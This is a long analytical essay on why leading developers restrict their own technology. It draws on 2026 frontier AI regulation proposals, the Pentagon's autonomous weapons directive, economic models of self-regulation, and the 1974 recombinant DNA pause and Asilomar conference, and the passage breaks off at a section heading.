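# Why leading developers propose limits on their own technology, and what those limits predict

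## What a self-imposed restriction is and how to tell whether it works

A self-imposed restriction is a limit on a technology that its own developers draft before any outside authority requires one. Scientists, armies and companies have all written such limits, mostly for fields in which they lead. They do this even though a leading developer (a company, research community or military at or near the front of a technology) seems to have the most to lose from a slowdown. Within about five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable AI models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the people with the most money, the most computing power and the most to lose were lobbying hardest for rules.

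Much of the evidence on why developers restrict their own technology comes from three cases. In July 1974 eleven scientists, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California and a set of federal guidelines followed. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It reissued the policy in 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. In 2023 AI companies also began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on testing their most capable models for severe risks and on the safeguards they will apply. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* described that company's version as a set of protocols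 for identifying dangerous capabilities ahead of time.

The groups that set these limits are in very different positions. Biologists compete for discoveries and depend on mostly public grants. A defense department writes rules for its own subordinates and measures itself against foreign armies, which those rules do not bind. AI companies sell a product, and a customer who is refused or delayed by one company can go to another.

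The word "before" in the definition applies loosely, because developers often write their own limits with a regulator already in mind. Members of Congress proposed controls on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, though none of their bills became law, and the federal government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models in the weeks when the three AI chiefs were publishing their plans.

### Four acts that share a name

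"Calling for limits" can mean several different things. The simplest is restricting one's own work. In the early 1970s Berg's colleague Robert Pollack worried that Berg's recombinant molecules, which carried tumor-virus genes, might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that the laboratory's staff were safe and held off further work with the molecules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody outside the laboratory had to do anything or give anything up.

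A rule for the whole field burdens competitors as well. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, proposed a standards body for every frontier laboratory, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whether it came from Google DeepMind or from a laboratory about to overtake it.

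Directive 3000.09 requires extra approval for certain autonomous weapons but bans no class of weapon. In this process, called senior review, three top officials must approve the weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Such a procedure can stop a project only if the reviewers refuse it or the prospect of review deters its sponsors.

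Finally, a developer can ask the government to act. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes a law requiring qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Until Congress agrees, Anthropic gives up little beyond the money it spends promoting the proposal.

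One document can hold several of these acts at once. In the 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues deferred two types of experiment themselves, urged scientists throughout the world to join them, and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up a committee that would, among other things, devise guidelines. Judging whether the letter worked therefore means checking separately whether the signers kept their word, whether other laboratories followed, and whether the NIH did as they asked, since the answers could easily have differed.

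The restrictions in AI companies' frameworks also need to be separated from the procedures. Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. A promise to hold the model back until those safeguards exist is a self-imposed restriction, while a promise to run tests and then deliberate is a procedure.

### Terms and tests

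A restriction is binding if it stops or delays something its author would otherwise have done. If a company promises not to build a product it never meant to build, that restriction is not binding.

Safety is locked in when a binding restriction stays in force because dropping it would hurt the developer more than keeping it. The developer weighs the delayed products, lost contracts and growing lead of a rival that come with keeping the limit against the fines, lost grants, resignations and public anger that would follow from dropping it. A faster rival increases the harm from keeping the limit, while a new law increases the harm from dropping it. A limit that was never binding does the developer almost no harm and can survive for decades for that reason alone, so a limit's age is poor evidence of lock-in.

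Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that a rule gives established firms over smaller or newer rivals. It can occur alongside lock-in, because firms that profit from a safety rule have a reason to defend it, and their defense may help keep it in place.

An outsider can check for these conditions by asking four things about any given limit.

One test of a self-imposed restriction is whether it stopped something its author would otherwise have done. The best evidence is a plan that existed beforehand, such as an experiment in preparation or a model with a release date. Berg and colleagues could point to several groups already planning recombinant experiments with viral, animal and bacterial DNA, and the signers conceded that their advice would postpone or perhaps end some worthwhile research. A restriction is much harder to judge when there is no record of it being applied. In 2019 a Pentagon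 spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review under the department's autonomous weapons directive. Gregory Allen, writing in 2022 in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, took the lack of applicants as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was. Breaking Defense suggested two more mundane possibilities, that no program had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review. Lawfare described leaders inside the department who treated the review as a de facto barricade, in which case the directive may have deterred projects that it allowed. The absence of reviews is consistent with all of these explanations, and only a project that someone dropped, delayed or redesigned because of the review would distinguish between them.

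A self-imposed restriction is better tested by whether its developer keeps it under pressure than by whether it lasts through a quiet period. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called unprecedented coercive actions. Loosening a limit is not always a failure, though. The federal guidelines on recombinant DNA contained a provision for amendment, and within a few years researchers' experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. When a developer relaxes a restriction, it matters whether the evidence about the risk or the pressure from competitors changed first.

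One test of a self-imposed restriction is whether anyone but its author can enforce it. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored the guidelines. Directive 3000.09 has no comparable outside enforcer, because the officials who apply it work for people who can rewrite it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and in June 2026 the president ordered an update of the whole directive within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

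To enforce a restriction, an outside body also needs the power to stop violations and a standard precise enough to apply. Third-party verification, a check on compliance by a body that the restricted party does not control, does not always include that power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted this difference between two proposals published eight days apart. Under OpenAI's, the evaluator cannot block a deployment, while under Anthropic's the government can. The central requirement of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons shows the problem with an imprecise standard. It says that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) pointed out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats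 explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. That is a fair reason, but it leaves an outside inspector with very little to measure.

*Did rivals' costs or market shares change?* A restriction can entrench incumbents, usually by imposing fixed costs. Suppose that compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 25 percent for a firm with revenue of $20 million. Axios made the same point about certification for AI models, noting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff it would require, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Hassabis would exempt developers whose models fall short of the frontier, which would spare most small firms but not one about to catch up. Higher costs for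 rivals are only a warning sign. Showing entrenchment would require evidence that fewer firms entered the market or that incumbents gained market share. It would also require separating the rule's effect from that of computing costs, which already keep most firms away from the frontier. The question matters less for the biologists and the Pentagon, since neither was defending a market share.

### Why motive and effect are separate questions

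None of these tests depends on why a developer proposed the restriction. Debate about self-imposed restrictions tends to start from motive. One side credits developers with conscience, while the other suspects them of pre-emption (restricting themselves to make a stricter law less likely) or of trying to raise rivals' costs (backing a rule because it burdens competitors more than themselves). Either side could be right about the motive and still be wrong about the result.

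The motive for a restriction doesn't show whether it works. If an AI company supports mandatory testing for biological risks only because smaller competitors cannot afford it, the public is still safer when the tests catch a model that would have helped someone make a pathogen. Researchers can also sincerely renounce a dangerous line of work and achieve nothing, because another laboratory takes it up within the month. Sometimes the reason is routine. Horowitz attributed the timing of the 2023 directive to a departmental rule that officials must reissue, update or cancel a directive every ten years, and we can't infer from that whether the review restrains anybody.

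The published text of the AI chiefs' 2026 proposals fits two explanations. Amodei says Anthropic first asked only for transparency laws because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and premature rules might have missed them. He says it moved on to binding rules when the risks became clear. Axios reported that critics fear regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Choosing between these explanations would not show whether the proposed tests can detect a dangerous model, which determines whether the public gains.

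Motive helps predict whether a company will keep restraining itself. A company that does so to head off a law loses its reason when the law is no longer likely, while one that does so because its customers or employees insist will continue as long as they insist. A motive is therefore best treated as a forecast of how the company will judge *K* and *D* under new conditions, and the company's later conduct can confirm or refute that forecast.

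### The selection problem

The cases people cite are a biased sample of the restrictions developers have tried. Asilomar is famous largely because it appeared to succeed. A pause that three laboratories proposed and nobody joined would leave little record beyond some letters. Suppose developers attempt twenty restrictions and four hold, and historians write about all four but only two of the sixteen failures. A reader of those histories would see four successes in six cases and estimate a success rate of 67 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. Recent cases may be biased the other way, because reporters cover a company's quarrel with the Pentagon but have little reason to cover a safeguard that everyone observes.

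Even a real success can be hard to interpret. According to the National Library of Medicine, laboratories universally observed the 1974 pause, and the dangers later turned out to be minimal. If so, the lack of a disaster is no evidence that the pause prevented one. The case can show that scientists can restrain themselves and that a funder can hold them to rules, but not how well such restraint works against a real and large hazard.

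The explanations also come from interested parties. The same history reports Berg's later view that the technology's success may owe much to the scientists' early caution, which Berg had organized. Hassabis and Amodei run companies that would live under the rules they propose. Interested parties can even misdescribe a public text. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official maintained that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator had always been in the loop. The directive contains no such requirement, as Allen had pointed out in 2022 when correcting an army colonel and a four-star general who believed it did.

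Statements that give critics an argument deserve more trust, because people seldom make them by accident. Horowitz made one by volunteering that the directive bans no weapon, and Berg and colleagues made one by admitting that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Texts and dated decisions are more trustworthy still, because an author cannot revise them afterwards to suit the outcome. The best remedy for selection bias is to study a whole industry and count every firm that made a promise, including those that broke it.

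## What economic theory says about the motives

Economists who study companies that restrain themselves, mostly in polluting industries, usually start by asking what the company gains. Their work suggests five motives for a leading developer. It may want to head off a stricter law, burden its competitors, protect a reputation it shares with its industry, or show outsiders that it is more careful than its rivals. Or it may fear a real danger that it cannot avert by holding back alone. One limit can serve several of these purposes. Innes and Sam (2008) listed deterring lobbyists, raising rivals' costs, avoiding liability and boycotts, and attracting fewer inspections as possible reasons for voluntary pollution cuts. But a developer would respond differently to changing circumstances depending on its motive, so an observer can often tell the motives apart.

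### Pre-emption

A company that faces a possible law can spend a little now to make the law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats this as a version of the old economic problem of how an established firm keeps a newcomer out of its market, with consumers as the newcomers and politics as the market. Consumers need time and money to campaign for a law. If companies restrain themselves enough, the further improvement from a law is no longer worth the effort, and nobody campaigns. An established firm normally deters a newcomer by worsening the newcomer's prospects, but these companies deter consumers from campaigning by making them better off.

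A company that wants to minimize its expected costs may offer a weak limit even when a stronger one would further reduce the chance of a strict law. Suppose, as an illustration, that the law would cost a developer 100 and has a 40 percent chance of passing. If the developer does nothing, its expected cost is 40. A serious limit that costs 20 and cuts the chance of the law to 10 percent brings the total to 20 + 10 = 30. A weaker limit that costs 5 and cuts the chance to 15 percent brings it to 5 + 15 = 20. Both are better than doing nothing, but the developer picks the weaker one because the stronger limit costs 15 more and reduces the expected cost of the law by only another 5.

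The public can still gain from a weak limit. Suppose the strict law would be worth 100 to the public, and the expected value with no limit is 40. If the weak limit leaves a 15 percent chance of getting the law and an 85 percent chance of getting only the limit, the public gains if the limit alone is worth more than about 29. That is plausible if the cheapest precautions provide most of the benefit, but much less so if safety depends on expensive ones, such as delaying a product. The public also saves the cost of campaigning. The main problem arises when people overestimate what the limit does, because they then stop asking for a law they would still want if they knew more.

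A voluntary program may also mean that no law was coming. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers schemes in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to firms that reach environmental goals. Earlier papers treated these schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they can instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes environmental taxes impossible. In that case, the voluntary limit does not pre-empt a law, and the public gets a small improvement it would not otherwise have had.

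If a developer limits itself to pre-empt regulation, it should tighten the limit when a bill gains support and loosen it after the bill dies, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms released less toxic waste as the threat of regulation grew, using growing membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for that threat. A developer trying to pre-empt regulation would also oppose the strict law, usually by arguing that its own limit makes the law unnecessary.

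### Capture and raising rivals' costs

Other companies want the law to pass. George Stigler argued in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese pointed out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that readers came to identify the article with regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in it.

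Stigler's claim was too strong. A ProMarket critique for the article's fiftieth anniversary listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with this claim as the main example. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder reading by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can both improve safety and benefit incumbents. For example, rules that require proof that a new drug is safe and effective may well protect patients, but they are also expensive to satisfy, and large established firms can afford that expense far more easily than small innovators can.

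The mechanism is easiest to see in a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones, which is the case that Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyzed. The dominant firm leads on price, and each small firm produces until the cost of one more unit (its marginal cost) reaches that price. When a rule raises the small firms' marginal costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more for what it already sells. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. In their algebra, this is sure to happen when

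rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ rise in leader's average cost > 1 + *d* / (*r* × *f*)

Here *d* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, *r* is the rivals' share of the market, and *f* is the percentage by which rivals expand output when the price rises by 1 percent. With the invented values *d* = 1, *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 2, the right-hand side is 2, so the rule has to raise rivals' costs more than twice as much as the leader's. If the rivals hold only a tenth of the market, the right-hand side rises to 6. A firm that already has nearly all the customers therefore gains little on price by raising its small rivals' costs. If it backs such a rule, it is more likely doing so to hold back a newcomer that might grow.

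Salop and Scheffman thought this tactic more attractive than selling at a loss to drive a rival out. It can work without the rival leaving the market, it raises profits immediately, and a mandatory product standard may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. They also found that a rule can raise profits throughout an industry even if it burdens every firm equally. This requires barriers to entry, customers who barely respond to price, and marginal costs that rise more than average costs. Under those conditions, prices rise by more than the average cost of compliance.

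Much of the cost of testing an AI model is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the number of customers. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, noted that the traditional theory had concentrated on costs that do vary with output. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. For illustration, $20 million a year is 0.2 percent of $10 billion in revenue and 20 percent of $100 million. However, a fixed cost gives the smaller company no reason to produce less while it stays in business, so the larger one profits only if the smaller one closes or never opens. Even then the gain may be modest. If the $100 million company closes, half its revenue moves to the leader, and the leader keeps 40 cents of each new dollar as profit, the leader makes $20 million, which is what it spent on compliance.

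A rule of this kind still needs public support. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome help in removing costly ones, but some feared he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle 1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Yandle thought these alliances succeeded most often where the public had a serious concern, since a measure that addresses it can also move money from one group to another.

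A developer that wants to burden its competitors needs a rule that covers them, because limiting only itself would send them business. Unilateral restraint is therefore evidence against this motive, unless the developer expects lawmakers to turn its own practices into a general standard, a possibility Innes and Sam list. Support for legislation proves less than critics often suppose, since a developer that sincerely fears an accident also wants the law to cover its rivals. The developer's reaction would be more revealing if legislators kept the safety requirements but paid for the testing with public money, or charged fees in proportion to revenue. A developer that fears an accident would have no reason to object, while one that wants to burden its competitors would lose most of the benefit it sought.

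### Shared reputation

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The leak also frightened Union Carbide's competitors. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled the lesson that "we could have the best performance in the world" and still suffer for another company's accident. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treated this as an example of a reputation commons, a term King, Lenox and Barnett had introduced earlier. Every firm in an industry benefits from the industry's reputation, as fishers benefit from a shared fishery, and any one firm can ruin it for the rest.

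Outsiders punish a whole industry partly because they cannot tell its members apart. When the US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup. Outsiders also sometimes treat companies alike because a common policy is easier to administer. Barnett and King also cited earlier research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that issued the recall.

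Barnett and King measured how accidents at one chemical firm affected others by following the share prices of 735 companies after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. An average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their market value before Bhopal, and about 1.1 percent in the five years after it. The loss became negligible after the industry set up Responsible Care, a self-regulation program. These losses are small to justify an industry-wide program, and Barnett and King took no position on whether they had prompted this one. They thought executives were more worried about another large accident, and the reports they collected from the time support this.

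Firms that share a reputation face a free-rider problem, because each benefits from the others' efforts to protect it whether or not it makes any itself. Imagine five equal companies. A precaution costs each of them 10 and lowers its chance of an accident by ten percentage points, and any accident would cost every company 40. One company's precaution then saves the industry 20 on average, but only 4 of that goes to the company that paid for it. All five would be better off if they all took the precaution, but none has a reason to go first.

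Size can solve part of this problem. If one company is so large that an accident would cost it 120 rather than 40, its own precaution saves it 12, so it will pay the 10 whatever the others do. That may help explain why industry leaders so often start these programs. But a leader's own good conduct may not be enough. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine companies, suggests that industry reputation is more and more often a "weak link" good, one whose level depends on the worst contributor. In that case, the leader gains much more by improving the laggards than by improving itself further.

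This theory predicts that a developer protecting a shared reputation will act after an accident, quite possibly someone else's, and will help its competitors become safer by sharing its methods, tools or staff time. Large chemical companies helped small ones in this way under Responsible Care. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would leave them to pay for safety improvements themselves.

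### Signalling

A careful company usually wants outsiders to be able to tell it apart from careless ones. Saying that it is careful doesn't help, because careless companies can say the same. Under the theory of signalling that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, an action conveys information about quality if a low-quality sender would lose more than it gained by taking it. Barnett and King used this theory to set out four conditions for an industry program. Joining must be too expensive for poor performers, and it must be worthwhile for good ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check that members comply. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual firms, for instance by choosing whose products to buy.

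What customers can learn from a safety certificate depends on the auditor. Suppose customers will pay a developer 30 more for a certified model. Passing an honest audit costs a careful developer 10 and a careless one 60, because the careless one has to rebuild its product. The careful developer gets the certificate and gains 20, while the careless one stays out, so customers can tell which is which. If anyone could get the certificate for 5 without an audit, both developers would take it, and customers would soon have no reason to pay extra.

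Many AI safety promises are close to the second situation. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing the companies that run AI models for customers and rates industry self-regulation without independent certification as the weakest. Three of the mechanisms it examines cannot work under that approach, because a company's attestations are meaningless in them without a trusted third party.

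Customers have the clearest reason to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers companies that build products on an AI model and bear safety-related costs of their own. They value a safer model, so its provider can charge more for access, and competition among them generally leads to more investment in safety. But customers pay only to avoid costs that fall on them. A leak of a client's data harms the client, so the provider's fees will reflect that risk. If a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, however, most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the provider or its customers.

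Limits can also signal a developer's conduct to staff and governments. A researcher choosing between employers can't inspect their safety practices before joining, but an expensive, public limit is some evidence of them. A government may respond to good conduct by inspecting less often, which is one of the rewards Innes and Sam list.

A company that adopts a limit to stand out, rather than to protect a shared reputation, loses its advantage if everybody matches it. It therefore publicizes the limit, invites auditors, and has little enthusiasm for a uniform law that would make the limit a legal minimum. It also favors safeguards that its audience can see. Barnett and King looked for signalling in Responsible Care by asking whether members suffered less than other firms when an accident happened elsewhere in the industry. They found no sign that members did, which is unsurprising because the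 program had no outside certification.

### Fear of harm when rivals may not stop

Developers who propose limits generally say they are worried about the danger. An economist would ask why a worried developer does not just stop. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and that responsible development might therefore require them to solve a collective action problem.

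A game in which two developers each choose to restrain themselves or race shows what kind of problem they might face. The numbers are illustrative payoffs for one developer, and the other's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then brings the developer 3*p* on average, and racing brings it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so when *p* is greater than one half. Both developers prefer that both hold back, but they may race anyway because each thinks the other probably will. Trust and information are enough to prevent a race in this game, because neither developer has any reason to race if inspectors can show each that the other is complying.

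Now suppose that the payoff from racing alone is 4 instead of 2. The expected payoff from racing is then 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is more than the 3*p* from holding back at every value of *p*. The developer races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information does not help. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing, which with these numbers must be greater than 1.

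People who disagree about whether developers can restrain themselves often disagree about whether that payoff is closer to 2 or to 4. It depends on how much a head start is worth and how dangerous the developer believes the technology to be. A company that expects a rushed product to hurt its business, or its employees and their families, will value winning alone less than a company that expects only profit. So fear can turn a prisoner's dilemma into the more hopeful game. The number of competitors also matters. If restraint is worthwhile only when four rivals all hold back, and each decides independently, each must be about 84 percent likely to hold back for the chance that all four do to exceed one half.

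A developer in the prisoner's dilemma has a selfish reason to ask to be regulated. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed this for a supply chain rather than for two rivals. In the paper's model, a company that makes a general-purpose AI model first invests in the AI model's safety. A specialist company then adapts it for some use and can invest further. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, but each pays for its own investment in full.

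With their simplest values and an even split of revenue, the final product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875. A rule that requires the first company to reach 0.5 and the second to bring the product up to 1 raises each company's earnings to 0.25. A voluntary agreement on the same levels would not hold, because once the first company has invested, the second earns more by stopping at 0.75. The second company then earns 0.3125 and the first earns 0.125, less than it would have earned without the agreement. The first company would foresee this and not make the agreed investment. A law serves as a commitment device by binding both companies, and Laufer and colleagues suggested that rational developers might seek one for that reason.

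In the same model, the general-purpose developer can also profit from regulation in a less admirable way. If the law sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the specialist and none for the developer, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach the floor on its own. The developer's earnings rise to 0.245, the specialist's fall almost to nothing, and the product is slightly less safe than with no law. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak floor of this type reduces safety however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. It therefore matters whether a developer that calls for regulation wants the requirements to fall on itself or on its customers.

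If a developer is really afraid and blames competition for its haste, it should also slow down once it has a comfortable lead, because it then loses little by holding back. It should be willing to pay for inspections of all developers, including itself, and should relax its limit when evidence suggests that the danger is smaller than it thought. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones, is harder to interpret. A frightened developer would write one in the first game, where restraint is worthwhile only if rivals also hold back, but so would a developer that wanted an excuse.

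### What keeps a limit in force

Whatever the original motive, a developer keeps a limit only while the cost of keeping it (*K*) is lower than the cost of dropping it (*D*). In the pre-emption example, the weak limit costs 5 to keep. Dropping it would raise the chance of the strict law from 15 percent back to 40 percent, at an expected cost of 25, so the developer keeps it. Suppose an election then makes the law ten times less likely in either case. Dropping the limit now costs 2.5, so the developer drops it, even though the danger has not changed. The other motives can weaken in similar ways, as when customers lose interest in a signal or the memory of an accident fades.

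Other people can raise *D*, most surely through a law with penalties. A law also lowers *K*, because it binds competitors too and so reduces the business that a developer loses by complying. Most other pressures work on one developer at a time. A customer whose contract names a safeguard can sue or leave if the developer drops it. A funder can withhold money, as the NIH could from biologists who ignored its guidelines. Employees with scarce skills can resign, which hurts the developer more if they join a rival.

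Insurers can raise *D* by making coverage conditional on the limit, though they too can have trouble telling companies apart. If they refuse everyone, they give companies no reason to be careful. After Bhopal, according to a broker whom Barnett and King quoted, underwriters were ready to turn away even chemical operations that posed no hazard to the public.

Reputation alone is probably the weakest of these supports. It hurts a developer only if outsiders notice the change, understand it and have an alternative to that developer. According to *Beyond Training*, AI companies' self-regulation currently depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies for enforcement.

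Even a limit that profits the company that proposed it can become too expensive to keep. Yandle observed that technological change can leave companies "hamstrung by the very rules that protected them", and gave the telephone company AT&T as an example. Regulation protected its monopoly while keeping it out of other fields. Then microwave links, computers and satellites, some based on the telephone companies' own inventions, made those fields more attractive than the protected one, and support for the old rules weakened. A developer at the front of a fast-moving technology faces a similar problem, because each new product that its limit forbids adds to *K* while the penalties in its contracts stay fixed.

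## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 pause, Asilomar and the guidelines that followed

When molecular biologists restricted recombinant DNA research in 1974, nobody was selling anything made with the technique. By September 1978, a young company called Genentech had used it to make human insulin in bacteria. The biologists' limits therefore had to hold while the potential revenue lost by following them rose steeply.

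### The experiment that raised the alarm

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher starts with a vector, a piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Many vectors are plasmids, small rings of DNA from bacteria. The researcher cuts the ring open with one enzyme, adds a fragment of DNA from another organism, and seals the joins with a second enzyme. The researcher then puts the ring into a host cell, usually a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and the cell copies the foreign fragment as it multiplies. A colony that grows from one such cell is a clone. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, had already proposed using such bacteria to produce human hormones.

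Another Stanford student, Janet Mertz, planned the experiment that alarmed people. She worked in Paul Berg's laboratory and wanted to copy the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in newborn laboratory animals, inside *E. coli*. Yi (2025) reconstructs what happened next in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course that Robert Pollack was teaching, and he objected to it. Berg saw no real danger at first. A colleague in the laboratory joined SV40 to a plasmid that October, but Berg suspended the work during the winter, before anyone had put the product into a living cell. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found a much easier way to join DNA, using the enzyme *Eco*RI. Mertz made more SV40 hybrids this way, then destroyed them in a sterilizer.

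According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg had not planned to put the hybrids into bacteria. Yi's account of Mertz's project contradicts this. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) also reports that Berg suggested the bacterial experiment to Mertz. If Yi and Peterson are right, Berg's restraint stopped an experiment that the laboratory was preparing to do.

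Microbiologists had reason to worry about colleagues like Berg, because most of the early researchers had trained as biochemists. The microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that they did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. Berg had the laboratory staff tested in 1973, and all of them had antibodies to SV40, although none was ill. The result is hard to interpret because SV40 had also contaminated early polio vaccines, which millions of people received in the 1950s.

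Berg's restraint lost him the lead in gene cloning. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), applied Mertz and Davis's technique to bacterial plasmids instead of tumor viruses. By March 1973 they had copied recombinant plasmids in *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then joined them to clone frog DNA, which he chose partly because it was less likely to raise safety concerns than other DNA. Berg heard about the frog experiment only after it had worked and was upset at being overtaken. One laboratory's restraint didn't stop gene cloning, but it helped steer the first experiments towards less worrying material.

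### From one laboratory to the whole field

Boyer announced the plasmid result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. Scientists had already been discussing the hazards for some time, though historians often date the public debate from this conference. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an evening in the summer of 1971 when about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily argued about genetic engineering until midnight. In 1973, for the first time, almost any competent laboratory could do the work. The Gordon participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned the academy that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for an expert panel, and the academy put Berg in charge of it.

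The panel met in April 1974, and its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on July 26. In it, Berg's group deferred two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to a vector. The group did not ask for a pause on putting other animal DNA into bacteria, which Morrow had done with frog DNA, and only advised scientists not to undertake such work lightly. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that Berg's group kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

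Cohen and Boyer signed the letter too. In November 1974, while the pause was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on their cloning methods. The application did not breach the promise to defer experiments, but it named two of the signers as inventors of a technique for which their colleagues were about to write rules.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at the Asilomar conference center from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide whether to end the pause. Three working groups had assessed the hazards from plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms.

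Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most experiments could go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk, which they divided into four levels. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and keep food and drink out of the room. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks, shower on leaving, and filter or burn the exhaust air. The participants also recommended biological barriers, which were bacteria and vectors so weakened that they could not survive outside a laboratory. They wanted scientists to put off a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

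The organizers had intended to present the statement as their own because they doubted that the meeting could agree on anything. The participants insisted on a vote and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly. Cohen, Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against them. The organizers then edited the text again, which annoyed some who had voted for it. Grace also reports that Cohen and Boyer claimed the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some scientists were afraid to vote as they thought. Fewer participants may therefore have been convinced than voted in favor.

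### What the guidelines required

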